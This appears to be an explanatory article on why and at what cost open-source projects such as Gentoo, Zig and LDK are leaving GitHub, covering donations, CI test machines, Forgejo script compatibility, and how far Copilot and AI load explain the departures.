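When a project leaves GitHub, contributors have to register elsewhere and learn a new procedure, and the project may be harder to find. But Maganti used to discover software through a part of GitHub that he has almost stopped visiting since GitHub redesigned it. If others have done the same, a project loses less by leaving than it would have a few years ago. Ghostty and LDK planned to keep a repository on GitHub, which takes little effort and lets people find them there. LDK also planned to keep taking bug reports on GitHub.

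Money is a more serious problem for some projects. Zig received a large part of its donations through GitHub Sponsors, which lets people support a project from their GitHub account. Its foundation called this income a liability and asked donors to switch to the non-profit Every.org. It also ended rewards such as printing sponsors' names in release notes, while it tried to arrange equivalents on Every.org. Every recurring donor has to move their donation, and some won't get round to it. Gentoo had the same trouble with its donors when it began moving its finances to SPI.

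In October, Forgejo added a "Donate" button that lists the ways to support a project (Forgejo, 2026). The button makes these options easier to find on sites running the new version, but it doesn't transfer existing sponsors.

Test machines are often the hardest thing to replace. GitHub gives public projects free machines running Linux, Windows and macOS. In the Bitcoin Core discussion, maflcko thought volunteers might run Linux machines again, as they had before, but couldn't imagine anyone offering to maintain a macOS machine, let alone a Windows one. LDK had a loose plan to rent macOS and Windows machines from Amazon but hadn't tested it by late July.

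The test scripts also need work. TheBlueMatt was right that Forgejo's format is nearly identical to GitHub's, but too optimistic about how the scripts run. Iain (2026), in *Which of your GitHub Actions survive a move to Codeberg*, found that many scripts fail when copied across. For example, a short name for a ready-made step refers to Forgejo's collection instead of GitHub's. One script reported success while doing nothing, which is worse than failing because a project could merge broken code for weeks before noticing that its tests had stopped.

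AI is making some of this work faster. On 20 July, TheBlueMatt reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written small changes to Forgejo in about half an hour each and repaired comments that were misplaced during LDK's migration. A volunteer project that accepts such help can now attempt a move that would once have taken weeks of programming, though it still needs someone to keep the server running afterwards.

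### Why Gentoo pays less

To leave GitHub, a project based there has to move its main repository, bug reports and tests, and perhaps its source of income. Gentoo had kept nearly all of these elsewhere, so it mainly had to adapt its pull request tools and persuade contributors to use another site.

Gentoo would have kept more than 90 percent of its commits even if every outside author had contributed through GitHub and stopped after the move. But it would have lost future developers, because many start as outside contributors. Zig took a larger risk, because a failed migration would also have disrupted its core developers.

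Gentoo could leave GitHub with little difficulty because it had spent years maintaining servers that GitHub would have replaced at no charge. Bitcoin Core's developers were considering whether to start doing that work with no sysadmin and no agreed budget, so their hesitation is understandable.

### How much Copilot explains

Gentoo is the only one of these projects that named Copilot as its main reason. Zig mentioned getting away from Copilot as a secondary benefit of leaving. Hashimoto, Graser and the person who set up the Haskell organization complained about reliability, and Guix wasn't on GitHub to begin with. These are only projects that explained themselves in public, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all departures Copilot caused. But they are enough to reject the idea that open source projects are leaving mainly because of Copilot's buttons and prompts.

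AI in general explains more of the departures than Copilot does. Bishop (2026) reported in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform* that AI coding tools had created more load than GitHub had planned for, and GitHub gives much the same explanation. Copilot's agents contribute to that load, but so do other companies' agents, which people would have used on GitHub even if Copilot had never existed. If GitHub had let maintainers block Copilot completely, Gentoo would have had much less reason to leave, but Ghostty would have had just as much reason as before.

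Zig and Maganti suggest another connection, that GitHub neglected its basic service while it worked on AI. Zig's evidence is fairly thin: a remark attributed to GitHub's chief executive, "embrace AI or get out", and the worsening performance of Actions. GitHub admitted in August that its working practices hadn't kept up with the pace of change, and said it had moved teams and resources to availability. This is consistent with the accusation but doesn't prove that Copilot had been taking those resources. GitHub hasn't scaled Copilot back since. In October, *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GitHub was opening every Copilot feature to Enterprise customers without a separate subscription.

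The people leaving don't agree about AI either. Zig's developers refuse contributions written with it, whereas TheBlueMatt used it to get LDK off GitHub.
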